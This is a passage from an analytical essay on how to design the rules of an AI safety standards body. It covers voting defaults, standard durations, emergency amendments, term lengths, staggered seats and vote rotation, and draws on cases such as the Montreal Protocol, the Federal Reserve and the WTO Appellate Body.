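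The less enthusiastic party usually prefers the strict standard, but it defends the light one as the default because the default matters only when the two parties disagree, and in those cases it always wants the light standard. Each party also expects the other to be stubborn, which makes a favourable default more valuable and both parties even more stubborn.

A higher threshold makes this worse, because more members must agree to a change and each has more reason to protect the default it likes. Under simple majority rule the problem disappears, at least if the members can be ranked from most to least strict, because the member in the middle then decides every vote and can always change the rule back.

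Founders who try to protect safety by making standards easy to tighten and hard to loosen could end up with the light standard more often. In an example from Dziuda and Loeper, three voters choose between two policies, which could be a strict and a light standard. If any two voters can change the policy either way, the light standard applies 69 percent of the time. If two votes can still adopt the strict standard but dropping it takes all three, the light standard would apply only 55 percent of the time if everyone voted for whatever they wanted at the moment. But because the voters know how hard the strict standard would be to drop, they almost never adopt it, and the light standard applies 99.96 percent of the time.

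Dziuda and Loeper suggest fixing the default in advance or letting rules expire. Britain's income tax, for instance, lapses unless Parliament renews it every year. A default can also adjust automatically to conditions, as in Sweden and France, which link the retirement age to life expectancy. An AI standards body could link the number of attempts in a test to how much computing power attackers can cheaply rent. Its members would still argue about which default to fix, since one that helps the group may hurt some members.

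### One-year and ten-year standards

How long a standard stays in force affects how hard members bargain over it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) divides an international agreement into two stages. Governments first bargain over which of several deals to adopt, and then each is tempted to cheat on the one they chose. Governments that care more about the future have more to lose by cheating, but they also gain more from getting their preferred deal, so they hold out longer for it.

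Suppose two leading developers want different versions of a test procedure. Each year a standard is in force, a developer gains 1 more from its own version than from its rival's. Each year without a standard leaves it 5 worse off than it would be under the rival's version. Both discount the future by 10 percent a year, and they hold out until one gives in. These numbers come from an example by Fearon in which the agreement lasts indefinitely and the parties have a 63 percent chance of settling within a year.

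V is the total value of winning, discounted to the present. In the model's slowest pattern of waiting, the cost of holding out a little longer equals the chance that the rival gives in during that time, multiplied by V. Each developer therefore gives in at a rate of 5/V per year, so the average wait with two developers is V/10 years.

| | One-year standard | Ten-year standard |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning (V) | 0.95 | 6.3 |
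| Average wait for agreement | 5 weeks | 7.6 months |
| Chance of agreement within three months | 93% | 33% |
| Time without a standard over ten years | About 10 months | 7.6 months |

The one-year standard is much quicker to agree on. But if it lapses every year and the developers have to start over, the short gaps add up to more time without a rule than the single long gap before a ten-year standard. The calculation also treats each negotiation as separate. If the developers expect the first version to become the model for the next nine, they will fight over it as though it lasted ten years.

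A short standard is also harder to enforce if no other standard follows it. In the two-developer model, a developer that cheats gains 2 per period until its rival finds out and loses 2 per period afterwards. If discovery takes six months, a one-year standard leaves only six months for punishment, so the losses roughly equal the gains. Under a ten-year standard, the punishment can last nine and a half years. A standing body can combine short standards with long punishments, because a developer that cheats on this year's standard has to negotiate the next one with the same members.

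In Fearon's model, the side that can best endure having no agreement has the advantage. In a second version, neither side knows how much the other loses from delay. Winning is worth 1 a year, and each side loses between 1 and 2 a year without an agreement. With the same discount rate, a party that loses 1.8 a year gives in after about 14 months, while one that loses 1.2 is prepared to hold out for 11 years. A large developer that can sell its models without a common standard could outlast a start-up whose customers insist on one.

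Compromise could shorten these delays. Fearon assumes only two possible deals, and he accepts that the parties might agree immediately if they could offer anything in between. In many of the case studies he reviews, governments failed to agree more because they couldn't settle the terms than because they feared cheating. But he warns that such studies look mostly at serious negotiations, which governments rarely start if they expect the deal to be unenforceable, and that they may sign something vague instead. A vague text such as the White House accord could therefore mean that the companies have postponed the hard bargaining, or that they doubt a detailed agreement would hold.

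### Four possible defaults

In the table, developers again want a standard of 30, institutes want 80 and the old standard is 40. The example allows one last proposal before the default takes effect.

| Default | If talks fail | What members could agree on instead | Who gains bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old standard continues | 40 | Nothing | Whoever likes the old standard |
| It lapses | 0 | 30 to 60 | Whoever can best manage without a rule, and whoever proposes last |
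| It tightens automatically | 60 | Nothing | Whoever wants stricter rules |
| An independent panel decides | 55, on average | About 55 | Whoever shares the panel's views |

Letting the old standard continue is the safest choice if an outdated rule is better than none. It avoids gaps, and companies know what to prepare for. But as models become more capable, an unchanged test may no longer detect the risks it was meant to detect, and developers who pass it easily have no reason to discuss a better one.

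If a standard lapses when members can't agree, those who value it may be more willing to compromise. This rule is dangerous for capability levels, because the companies that find the safeguards most expensive may be happy to let them expire. It works better for temporary restrictions, especially those whose usefulness nobody can yet judge.

If standards tightened automatically, the developers would have to win votes for a delay, while the institutes could wait. But the schedule may require a safeguard that nobody has managed to build by the due date. Then either the body grants a hurried exemption or several companies break the rule at once. The charter could let the testing institutes postpone a step once, for up to six months, if they find that no developer can meet it.

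A panel gives each side less reason to hold out for a default it likes. If neither side can predict the panel's decision, both may prefer to settle near the middle. But if the members believe that the panel will choose 75, the institutes will wait for its decision, and the main dispute will be over who appoints the panel. The body could require the panel to pick one of the two sides' final offers unchanged, so that an extreme offer would risk losing to a moderate one.

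Combining two of the defaults would probably work best for capability levels and test procedures. The old standard could continue for six months after a failed vote, and then the panel would decide. The developers could delay a stricter rule for only six months by refusing to agree, and the body would always have a standard.

### Trading votes across standards

Members who negotiate several standards at once can make deals that would be impossible on one. Suppose the leading developers would lose 2 from a new capability level and the smaller developers would gain 3, because it applies only to the most capable models. The smaller developers would lose 2 from a faster incident-reporting rule, because they would need extra staff, and the leading developers would gain 3, because they would hear about attacks sooner. Everyone else supports both. At a threshold of 13, each proposal fails on its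 own because the three developers who dislike it can block it. If members vote on the two together, each group of developers gains 1 overall, so both standards pass.

Trading works because each group gives way on the rule it cares about less. It also creates more possible compromises, so members have less reason to wait for the other side to give in completely.

The same method can weaken standards when the harm falls on people outside the deal. Suppose the leading developers want to exempt models used only inside their companies from incident reporting, while the smaller developers want to exempt open-weight models from a pathogen test. Each exemption is worth 2 to the group that asks for it and causes expected harm of 3 to the public. The six developers support each other's exemptions and win over the two deploying firms by limiting the firms' liability. That gives them 8 votes, enough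 for a simple majority. Together, the exemptions are worth 4 to the developers and cause expected harm of 6 to the public.

At a threshold of 10, they would also need two votes from the institutes or experts, who have more reason to object. But if a strict standard needs 13 votes, a few members might each demand a small exemption in return for their votes, and together the exemptions could leave the standard covering very little.

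When a trade is split across two meetings, the group that gets what it wants at the first may break its word at the second. A single vote on both texts removes that risk. To keep bad exemptions from passing unnoticed in such packages, a charter could require the independent experts to publish an assessment of each exemption before the vote, and allow any four members to demand a separate vote on it.

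### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricts chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, set limits that tightened automatically by default. As part of a deal with developed countries, developing countries got more time to comply and, from 1991, money from a Multilateral Fund, which Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* describes as a way to encourage them to join. The treaty also restricted trade with non-members in CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, so that manufacturers couldn't escape the limits by moving their factories.

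The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) scheduled a 50 percent cut in CFCs from 1986 levels. The cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A country that wanted to stop the cut therefore had to assemble a large majority.

Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, as it stood in 2018, the parties can also tighten the limits through a procedure called adjustment. They must assess the limits at least every four years using scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts. The panels have up to a year to report to the parties, who decide whether to change the limits.

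The secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. Any country may still set stricter limits of its own.

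The requirement for two majorities came later, in the 1990 London Amendment. UNEP's text of the amendment shows that it replaced a condition that the countries in favour account for at least half of total consumption, under which a few large consumers could have blocked a change. Requiring two majorities protects developing countries as a group, however little they consume.

Only limits on chemicals already listed in the treaty can change this way. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which countries must ratify. Adjustments can take effect sooner. The first ones, agreed in London on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The London Amendment, from the same meeting, took effect only in 1992, according to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*.

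The limits on CFCs became much stricter within five years, according to a summary by NOAA, the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere. The 1987 agreement required a 50 percent cut by 1998. In 1990, the parties agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming the most damaging chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for CFCs to 1996.

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, five in the 1990s and one each in 2007 and 2018. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) quotes an earlier judgement that the treaty reduced nearly 100 chemicals by nearly 100 percent over 30 years. The adjustment procedure doesn't fully explain this success, because the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and the development of substitutes also made governments more willing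 to act.

An AI body could copy the ozone negotiators' procedure, but it would lack the conditions that helped that procedure work. Governments can count tonnes of CFCs, and each country reports its figures every year, so the negotiators could adjust a number. Nobody has an equally simple measure of how dangerous a model is, and AI developers may disagree about what to measure.

Chemical companies could sell substitutes when they gave up CFCs. Some AI safeguards also let a company keep selling its product, but a rule against releasing a highly capable model may leave the company with nothing comparable to sell. Trade restrictions would also be harder to apply to AI, because customs officers can stop a shipment of CFCs more easily than a government can stop people from downloading an open-weight model.

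Outvoted companies can leave a voluntary AI body. The body could deny companies that leave certification and access to shared test results, but this would deter only those that valued these benefits. The body also has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. It could create one fairly cheaply by charging the largest developers for tests that small developers can't afford.

### Matching review periods to the speed of AI

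The Montreal timetable is too slow for frontier models. A change takes two years if the experts take a full year, the meeting is six months later, and the result takes effect six months after that.

AI models can improve a lot in six months. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models cope with unfamiliar interactive environments. The best frontier model scored 0.5 percent at release. By September, the best score on the foundation's like-for-like setup was 62.7 percent. If a body had set a safety rule in March on the assumption that models would do badly at such tasks, the rule would have been wrong by September, and an annual review would have left it in place until the following March.

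Scores on one benchmark can rise faster than the capabilities that matter for safety, so this isn't a good reason to rewrite everything twice a year. But the age of the evidence behind a standard depends on both how often the standard is reviewed and how long it takes to agree on a change. The table compares the Montreal timetable with two possible schedules for an AI body. The 11 months in the second row is how long ISO/IEC 42001 took from the end of public comment to publication.

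| Interval between reviews | Time needed to make a change | Age of the evidence in use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | 2 to 6 years |
| 1 year | 11 months | 11 to 23 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 2 to 8 months |

Two months is realistic only for small changes. The body could copy the Protocol's distinction and use a quick procedure to change a number in an existing standard, such as how many attempts a tester gets or what score triggers safeguards. New kinds of tests and new duties would go through full drafting and comment. The charter should list which numbers members can change quickly, since otherwise they will argue about the procedure whenever they dislike a proposal.

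Reviews should have a trigger besides the calendar. The institutes could run a fixed set of tests on every major release and start a review within 30 days if a score crossed a level agreed in advance. Members would have to keep most of the questions secret so that developers couldn't train models on them, and change the set when models began to get nearly everything right.

Frequent reviews can also make weaker parties less willing to agree. Tingley, writing about bargaining and war, explains that a party whose rival is growing stronger may choose a damaging conflict now, because the rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. This is more tempting when the weaker party cares more about the future. A small developer that expects the leaders to pull ahead might likewise reject a fair standard if the leaders could renegotiate all of it in six months. The body could review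 technical numbers twice a year but guarantee the small developers' exemptions for two or three years, unless a test showed that an exempt model had become dangerous.

### Emergency amendments

Even a two-month procedure would have been too slow when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026. A charter can let the body act within days by shortening the notice period, lowering the voting threshold or giving a small committee temporary powers. In the example body, two institutes could call an emergency vote at 48 hours' notice, and the body could adopt a rule lasting 90 days with 8 votes.

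Developers and deploying firms could abuse this procedure by declaring that a safeguard was causing an emergency and using their 8 votes to suspend it just before a product launch. The charter should therefore allow emergency votes only to add or tighten a restriction. If a safeguard did cause harm, such as by shutting down a hospital's software, the institutes could suspend it for that hospital alone.

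Competitors could also use emergency restrictions against each other. The institutes and experts hold 7 votes, so they would need only one company to reach 8. A developer might supply that vote if the restriction delayed a rival's release by three months. Requiring the restriction to cover every model with the same capability would reduce this incentive, though a company with no such model would still lose nothing. The institutes should also have to publish their evidence within a week, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

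A temporary rule can become permanent through repeated renewal. Dziuda and Loeper note that many provisions of the USA Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, had a four-year limit. Congress made most of them permanent in 2006. An AI body could be allowed to renew an emergency rule only once, by the ordinary threshold, and prohibited from adopting another on the same subject for the following six months unless a new incident occurred.

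A firm expiry date may also make companies more willing to support a restriction. If a 90-day rule became the default at the next negotiation, even a developer that agreed with it now would have good reason to vote no. Voting yes is much less risky if the previous standard automatically returns on day 91 and negotiations on a permanent rule start from there.

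## Setting term lengths, staggering and rotation of seats

Term lengths determine how many members leave each year and affect how much work members put into standards that take longer than a year to finish. An expert who votes for a 90-day emergency rule may have left the body before it decides on a permanent one.

Long terms can make the four experts in the example body more independent, because an expert with a five-year term can vote against every company and keep the seat. For company and government delegates, long terms mainly add experience. A company can replace its delegate at any time, so a five-year term gives the delegate time to learn the job but no protection from the employer.

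### What central banks gain from long terms

A government facing an election may want lower interest rates than the economy can sustain, and long terms help central bankers refuse. The law that created the US Federal Reserve gave board members ten-year terms, staggered so that a seat normally opened only once every two years. The president could remove a member only for cause. Congress lengthened the terms to 12 years in 1933 and 14 in 1935, as Fed chairman William McChesney Martin explained in a 1964 statement that Nelson (2026) quotes. With seven seats and 14-year terms, a president who relied on expiring terms would not appoint a majority until the eighth year in office. Members often leave early, so presidents usually make more appointments than that.

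Christopher Waller, who now sits on the Federal Reserve Board, began studying its design as a doctoral student. In the speech *Thank you, John*, Waller (2025) recalls wondering whether a central bank has to rebuild its credibility from nothing when a respected chairman leaves. In his model, two parties disagree about inflation, and whichever wins an election appoints new board members. Members serve long, staggered terms, cannot be fired, and decide by majority vote. An election changes policy only gradually, because most members were appointed after earlier elections. Voters still have some influence through the new appointments. Waller has an obvious interest in praising the board he sits on, but an AI body could use the same design to prevent one change of government, or one new nominating committee, from replacing all its experts at once.

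Waller and Walsh (1996), in *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths*, find that long terms for central bankers reduce the effect of electoral surprises, but that terms can be too long if society's preferences shift permanently. Lindner (2000), in *Long term appointment of central bankers*, describes a similar trade-off, in which longer terms make policy more moderate but raise the risk that the board no longer reflects what voters want.

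By contrast, Gersbach, Jackson and Tejada conclude in *The Optimal Length of Political Terms* that larger and more frequent swings in the electorate favour longer terms for elected politicians. In their model, policy changes cause losses, and short terms allow more changes. The two results are compatible if the swings tend to reverse. A long-serving board can reasonably wait out a swing that the next election may undo, but waiting doesn't help with a permanent shift.

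An AI body will face both temporary political pressure and lasting technical change. A new government might want looser rules for four years, which is a reason to give experts long terms. But when agents learn to break into other companies' systems, the standards have to cover that from then on, and an expert appointed to assess chatbots may know little about it. Changes like this are common in frontier AI, so 14-year terms would be far too long.

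Term length can also affect who gets the job. Hahn (2014), in *An argument in favor of long terms for central bankers*, finds that governments choose central bankers who are more averse to inflation when terms are longer. A comment on *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths* argues that the appointee's aversion to inflation and the term length must be determined together. Similarly, a committee filling an AI expert's seat for eight years might choose someone steady and uncontroversial, even though the body needs a specialist in the latest test methods.

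Experts become more useful as they learn the job and less useful as their knowledge ages. For a rough calculation, suppose an expert's work is worth 50 in the first year and 100 in the second, and its value then falls by a fixed amount each year. The table shows the average yearly value over the whole term.

| Annual loss after the second year | Two-year term | Three-year term | Five-year term | Eight-year term |
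|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 82 | 84 | 81 |
| 10 | 75 | 80 | 78 | 68 |
| 20 | 75 | 77 | 66 | 44 |

A three-year term is close to the best choice in every row, and a five-year term is better only if knowledge goes out of date slowly. These invented figures leave out independence, which favours longer terms, and depend on the assumption that people work equally hard however long their terms are.

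### Argentina's lottery for term lengths

People with secure seats may stop working hard. In some economic models, politicians work harder when they face voters more often. This is difficult to test because countries choose term lengths for reasons that may also affect how hard their politicians work. Dal Bó and Rossi (2011), in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, avoided this problem by studying two occasions when Argentina assigned term lengths at random.

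When Argentina returned to democracy in December 1983, voters elected all 254 members of its lower house at once. The constitution required elections for half the seats every two years, so half the members had to start with a two-year term and the rest with the usual four. Each party's delegation from each province split its members into two groups, as equal in size as possible, before anyone knew which group would get the longer term. A public draw in January 1984 then assigned the terms. In 2001 a similar lottery gave 71 senators terms of two, four or six years.

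Dal Bó and Rossi compared the members' work over the first two years, when both groups were serving. According to J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, deputies with two-year terms attended 79.8 percent of floor sessions and 50.8 percent of committee sessions. Those with four-year terms attended 2.5 and 6.3 percentage points more. They also introduced almost twice as many bills that became law. Longer terms raised a combined index of all the effort measures by 0.21 standard deviations in the lower house and 0.46 in the Senate.

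An earlier version of the study, Dal Bó and Rossi (2008), *Term Length and Political Performance*, found little evidence that members with short terms did less because they were busy campaigning. If campaigning were the cause, the gap should have widened in the second year and been larger for members from distant provinces, who had to travel further to campaign. Neither pattern appeared consistently. In the Senate, members with six-year terms also did more in their first two years than those with four-year terms, although neither group was campaigning yet.

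Dal Bó and Rossi think people with longer terms work harder because they are more likely to see the results. An Argentine bill took 327 days on average from introduction to approval, and only a quarter of the deputies in the sample won re-election. A longer term had less effect on members who could expect to be re-elected anyway because they were high on their party lists.

This applies well to a body that writes standards. The average internet standard in Simcoe's study took 774 days. At that pace, a member who submitted a draft on the first day of a two-year term would leave about six weeks before it was finished. That member might reasonably choose to make small corrections rather than start a difficult new test that a successor would complete.

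Longer terms raised effort about as much for senators who had served before as for newcomers. Dal Bó and Rossi suggest that some political expertise goes out of date as the issues change, so experienced people have to keep learning and need enough time to make it worthwhile. If so, a founder can't make up for short terms just by choosing veterans.

The measures count how much deputies do but don't assess its quality. One deputy introduced 123 bills, of which one passed, while another introduced only one, which also passed. The lottery also covered only terms of two to six years, so it can't show whether effort would fall in a ten-year term. Titiunik (2016) studies three American states that assigned legislators' terms at random, and Dal Bó and Rossi report that her earlier results for Arkansas and Texas are consistent with theirs.

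### Keeping people honest until they leave

An expert might promise in December to support a small developer's exemption in March, in return for help with a pathogen test. If the expert's final term ends in April, they risk little by breaking the promise, because after that the other members cannot retaliate by refusing to work with them. Breaking it may also please a future employer.

The problem is worse if everybody's term ends on the same day, because then nobody has a reason to keep promises at the last meeting. Members know this at the meeting before, so they have no reason to keep promises then either, and so on back to the first meeting. Staggered terms prevent this, because at every meeting some members still expect to need each other's help.

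*Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) showed that people who serve for a limited time cooperate more if the organisation continues indefinitely. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proved more generally that members can approximately sustain any outcome that benefits them all, provided their terms and the periods in which they overlap are long enough.

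In a small game that shows how this works, four members each get 100 tokens every period. A token that a member keeps earns only that member 10 cents, while a token given to the group earns each of the four 4 cents. Each member therefore earns $16 a period if they all give everything and $10 if nobody gives anything. Suppose each member serves four periods and a newcomer replaces one member after every period. They agree to give everything in their first three periods and keep everything in their last. If anyone breaks this rule, nobody gives again.

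| What a new member does | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | $12 | $12 | $12 | $22 | $58 |
| Keeps all tokens from the start, and newcomers hear about it | $18 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $48 |
| Keeps all tokens from the start, and newcomers don't hear about it | $18 | $14 | $14 | $14 | $60 |
| Gives nothing, because all four terms end together | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $40 |

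A member who follows the rule earns $12 in each of the first three periods, because three members give and one keeps. In the last period, the same member keeps $10 and receives $12 from the others, for a total of $58 over all four periods. A member who cheats in the first period earns an extra $6 then, but cooperation ends and the total falls to $48.

The rule accepts that departing members may be selfish. yyasuda (2005), a blogger, describes the same bargain between young and old, in which everyone accepts selfishness in a person's last few periods, but a young person who refuses to cooperate ends the agreement. Cremer adds that it can be best to give the newest people the hardest tasks. An AI body could give newcomers much of the drafting and reserve the more attractive posts, such as leading a working group, for members near the end of their terms who have done their share.

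The third row shows why newcomers need to know what happened before they arrived. Each newcomer assumes the others are cooperating and gives 100 tokens in their first period, so the cheat can profit from every new arrival and earns $60 instead of $58. An AI body should therefore give every new delegate the record of broken promises and violations before their first vote. In *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games*, Lagunoff and Matsui (2001) study what memory and communication can do in organisations where newcomers did not witness earlier events.

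The body also has to discover cheating while the person responsible is still serving. If discovery takes 18 months, a delegate with a three-year term can cheat during the second half of it without being punished. With evenly staggered terms, an average of 7.5 of the 15 delegates would be late enough in their terms to escape punishment, compared with 4.5 if terms lasted five years. Cutting the delay to six months would reduce these averages to 2.5 and 1.5. Penalties for violating a standard should fall on the company, which remains a member after its delegate leaves. For experts, the body could hold back a fifth of each year's pay until a year after the term ends, and keep it if they turn out to have hidden a conflict of interest.

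Experiments give these theories only partial support. In *Birth, death and public good provision*, Duffy and Lafky (2015) ran a game with the same payoffs and 152 students. Some groups of four stayed together for 12 periods. In the others, a new person replaced one member every three periods, and nobody played for more than 12. Contributions fell less over time in the changing groups, and people also gave more in their own last period. Newcomers saw no record of earlier contributions, so the threat of punishment by later generations can't fully explain this. Some of the benefit may have come from newcomers starting out generous.

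Xu and Potters (2018), in *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations*, compared replacing members one at a time with replacing both at once in two-person organisations. They found at best weak evidence that overlap increases cooperation. Newcomers responded to the organisation's history, but not enough to make much difference. In Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, people did not take advantage of the overlap on their own, though some adopted a strategy of punishing defectors when the researchers recommended it. This suggests that a charter should spell out what members owe each other, because delegates may not work it out for themselves.

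### Staggering terms in the example body

Suppose all 15 delegates in the example body serve fixed terms, nobody can serve twice, and an equal number of terms end each year. With three-year terms, five seats change hands each year. Just after each change, five delegates are new, five have served one year and five have served two, so the average time served is one year. With five-year terms, three seats change hands each year and the average is two years.

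Allowing one reappointment changes these figures considerably.

| Term | Share who serve a second term | Newcomers per year | Average service just after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | None | 5 | 1 year |
| Three years | Half | 3.3 | 2 years |
| Three years | All | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| Five years | None | 3 | 2 years |
| Five years | Half | 2 | 3.7 years |
| Five years | All | 1.5 | 4.5 years |

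Three-year terms with half the delegates reappointed give the same average service as single five-year terms, but an expert who hopes for a second term has to please whoever decides on it. If the members vote on reappointments by simple majority, the companies' eight votes are enough to keep lenient experts and drop strict ones. Having an outside committee decide would be safer, although experts might then try to please the committee.

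A single five-year term removes this temptation and, judging by Argentina's experience, seems likely to encourage people to take on longer projects. The body would have to keep a poor choice for longer and would lose a good one after five years, but these drawbacks are probably worth accepting for the experts. Company delegates answer to their employers anyway, so renewable three-year terms would not make them less independent and would let the body keep useful people.

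Founders also have to stagger the first terms. They could copy Argentina and draw these terms by lot within each group. The leading developers, the other developers and the institutes have three delegates each, so if full terms last three years, one delegate from each group would start with a one-year term, one with two years and one with three. The two deploying firms and four experts would fill the remaining two places at each length. A draw across all 15 seats that ignored the groups could give all four experts one-year terms, and a single committee could then replace them together a year later.

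If the three-year terms on the UN scientific panel on AI all end together, the panel will have continuity only if some members are reappointed. A founder who sees advantages in having members start together could avoid this problem by staggering the terms after the first.

### How the WTO's Appellate Body ran out of members

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal in a dispute between governments. Members served four-year terms and could be reappointed once. Governments had to appoint them by consensus, so any one government could block an appointment.

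The United States complained that the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body exceeded its powers, missed its deadlines and treated its own earlier rulings as binding. From 2017 it blocked all new appointments. By the autumn of 2018 only three members remained, and two of their terms ended on 10 December 2019. The last member couldn't hear a new case alone and left when their term ended the following November. A government that lost a case could then block the ruling by appealing, because nobody could hear the appeal. The European Union and more than a dozen other governments agreed in 2020 to use arbitration among themselves instead.

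A better appointment rule would not have settled the quarrel. If the other governments could have outvoted the United States, it might have ignored the rulings or left. But the consensus rule let an unhappy member block appointments and wait for terms to expire, without having to persuade anyone, propose a reform or give up its own membership.

In the example body, staggering would determine how fast the same thing happened.

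| Years without appointments | Delegates left, three-year terms | Delegates left, five-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |

If a proposal always needs 12 votes, then after a year the body with three-year terms could adopt nothing, and the body with five-year terms could adopt only proposals that all its remaining delegates supported. Setting the threshold at 80 percent of filled seats would keep either body working for longer, but with three-year terms, four people could adopt a standard for the whole industry after two years.

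The best protection is to stop any one group from blocking appointments. Each company and institute should name its own delegate, and an outside committee should choose the experts without needing the members' approval. If the committee misses its deadline, it could draw a name from a shortlist it published at the start of the year.

A charter can also let members hold over, which means staying in their seats until a successor arrives. This avoids sudden gaps, but it gives anyone who likes the current expert a reason to delay the next appointment. If appointments required 13 votes, the three leading developers could keep a lenient expert in office indefinitely by rejecting every candidate. Limiting holding over to six months, then filling the seat by the draw from the shortlist, would make delay much less useful to them.

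Someone whose term ends while they are judging a violation is a special case, because a replacement would have to start again. The WTO's Appellate Body let departing members finish their cases under its own working procedures, and the United States objected that only governments could extend a term. Founders can avoid this dispute by writing the extension into the charter, perhaps with a 90-day limit.

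If the example body set a quorum (the minimum number of people who must be present) of 10, any six delegates could stop a meeting by staying away. The body hardly needs a quorum if its voting threshold is a share of all filled seats, because an absence then has the same effect as a vote against. It would do better to require a minimum number of filled seats. With fewer than 10 filled, for example, it could extend existing standards and correct errors but not adopt new ones. A seat that a company deliberately left empty would count toward this minimum, so that companies could not block new standards by withdrawing their delegates.

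### Rotating votes among people who stay in the room

Term limits replace a body's members, while rotation shares a fixed number of votes among members who all remain involved. The European Central Bank began rotating votes in January 2015, when Lithuania became the nineteenth country to adopt the euro. The six members of the bank's executive board always vote. The heads of the national central banks share another 15 votes, which rotate monthly. Those without a vote still attend and speak.

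The heads of the five largest countries' central banks share four of those votes, so each can vote 80 percent of the time. After Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, the other 16 shared 11 votes, so each could vote about 69 percent of the time. The large countries accepted sometimes having no vote in return for voting more often than the small ones.

In the United States, the committee that sets interest rates has 12 votes. The seven governors and the president of the New York Fed each have a permanent vote. The presidents of the other 11 regional banks rotate through the remaining four votes on a fixed yearly schedule, but all 11 attend every meeting.

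Ehrmann, Tietz and Visser (2022), in *Voting Right Rotation, Behavior of Committee Members and Financial Market Reactions*, tested the idea that presidents without a vote compensate by talking more against the idea that having a vote motivates presidents. They found that presidents did not use speeches and contributions at meetings to make up for their lost votes.

This matters for small developers that share votes. Suppose six of them share the three votes in the example body and alternate by year. A bank president in a non-voting year still has a salary, a research staff and a seat at every meeting, but a company with 40 employees might stop reading drafts until its next voting year and be less informed when it votes.

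Yearly rotation also rewards delay, as short terms for experts do. Opponents of a standard who are one vote short in December can wait until January, when a friendlier company may hold one of the small developers' votes. The body could instead assign votes by project, drawing three of the six companies by lot when it opens each one. Those three would keep their votes on that standard until it passed or failed, so delay would not change who voted. Over several projects, each company would vote on about half the standards.

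### The price of a temporary vote

A member that holds a vote for only a short time may also be tempted to sell it. The UN Security Council has five permanent members and ten others that serve two-year terms. Five of the ten leave each year and can't return immediately. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) used records from 1946 to 2001 to test whether developing countries received more American aid while they held a temporary seat.

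American aid to a country rose by 59 percent on average when it joined the council, and aid from the UN rose by 8 percent. Aid increased sharply in the year a country was elected and fell back almost as soon as it left. This timing suggests that aid didn't rise simply because the seat made a poor country's needs more visible, or because the country was gaining both aid and influence as it became more involved in world affairs, since those effects would probably have outlasted the term.

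The increase was also larger in years with a major international crisis, when a vote on the council was worth more. Countries can't choose to serve in such a year, because they win election before anyone knows whether a crisis will happen. The UN money seems to have come mainly through UNICEF, the children's agency, where the United States has long had great influence.

Kuziemko and Werker studied payments, so their findings don't prove that any country changed its vote. A resolution needs nine votes, so the permanent members can't pass one alone. This can make temporary members' votes worth buying, even though one measure of voting power gives each temporary member less than 0.2 percent of the council's total, compared with 19.6 percent for each permanent member. Donors can also punish countries for how they vote, as the United States did when it cut aid to Yemen after Yemen refused to support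 the use of force against Iraq.

A leading AI developer could buy a small developer's vote through what looks like ordinary business, such as cheap computing power, early access to a model or an investment. If a new safeguard would cost the leading developers $50 million in delayed sales, and they needed one ally to block it at a threshold of 12, $2 million worth of discounted computing would be a bargain for them. The small developer might not get another offer like it once its turn to vote was over.

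The secretariat could use Kuziemko and Werker's method to look for this. Members that share votes would report in confidence what they paid for computing and model access before, during and after each turn. A discount that lasted only for the turn would need explaining. Because the prices are commercially sensitive, only an outside accountant should see the reports.

Drawing the three voters on the day of the decision would make votes more expensive to buy. With a published schedule, a company that needs one vote can pay one developer. If the body drew three of six developers at random that day, the company would have to pay four to be certain that at least one had a vote. But the developers wouldn't know in advance whether the draft was worth studying. The body should draw the names at the start of a project for routine test procedures, where small developers' attention matters more than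 the risk of bribery. It should draw them on the day of the decision for capability levels, where a vote could be worth millions.

### Choosing between rotating seats, votes and chairs

The Security Council's presidency also rotates monthly among all 15 members. According to Kuziemko and Werker, the president has some control over the agenda and the order of votes on amendments. Rotating the chair therefore shifts power between members without changing their voting rights.

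| What rotates | What others keep | When it is useful | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seat | Nothing until their turn | When meetings have to stay small | Frequent newcomers, and votes that are cheap to buy |
| A vote | A place in the room and the right to speak | When there are more members than votes | Less involvement, and decisions timed to suit one side |
| The chair | A seat and a vote | When no member trusts another to run every meeting | Inexperienced chairs, and an agenda that suits the current one |

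For the small developers, a rotating vote is better than a rotating seat. Seating six delegates instead of three would not make a 15-vote body unmanageable, and the three without votes could still point out that a test would be too expensive for them. With 30 small developers, the meetings would become too large, and having the companies elect three delegates for full terms would make more sense than changing three seats every few months.

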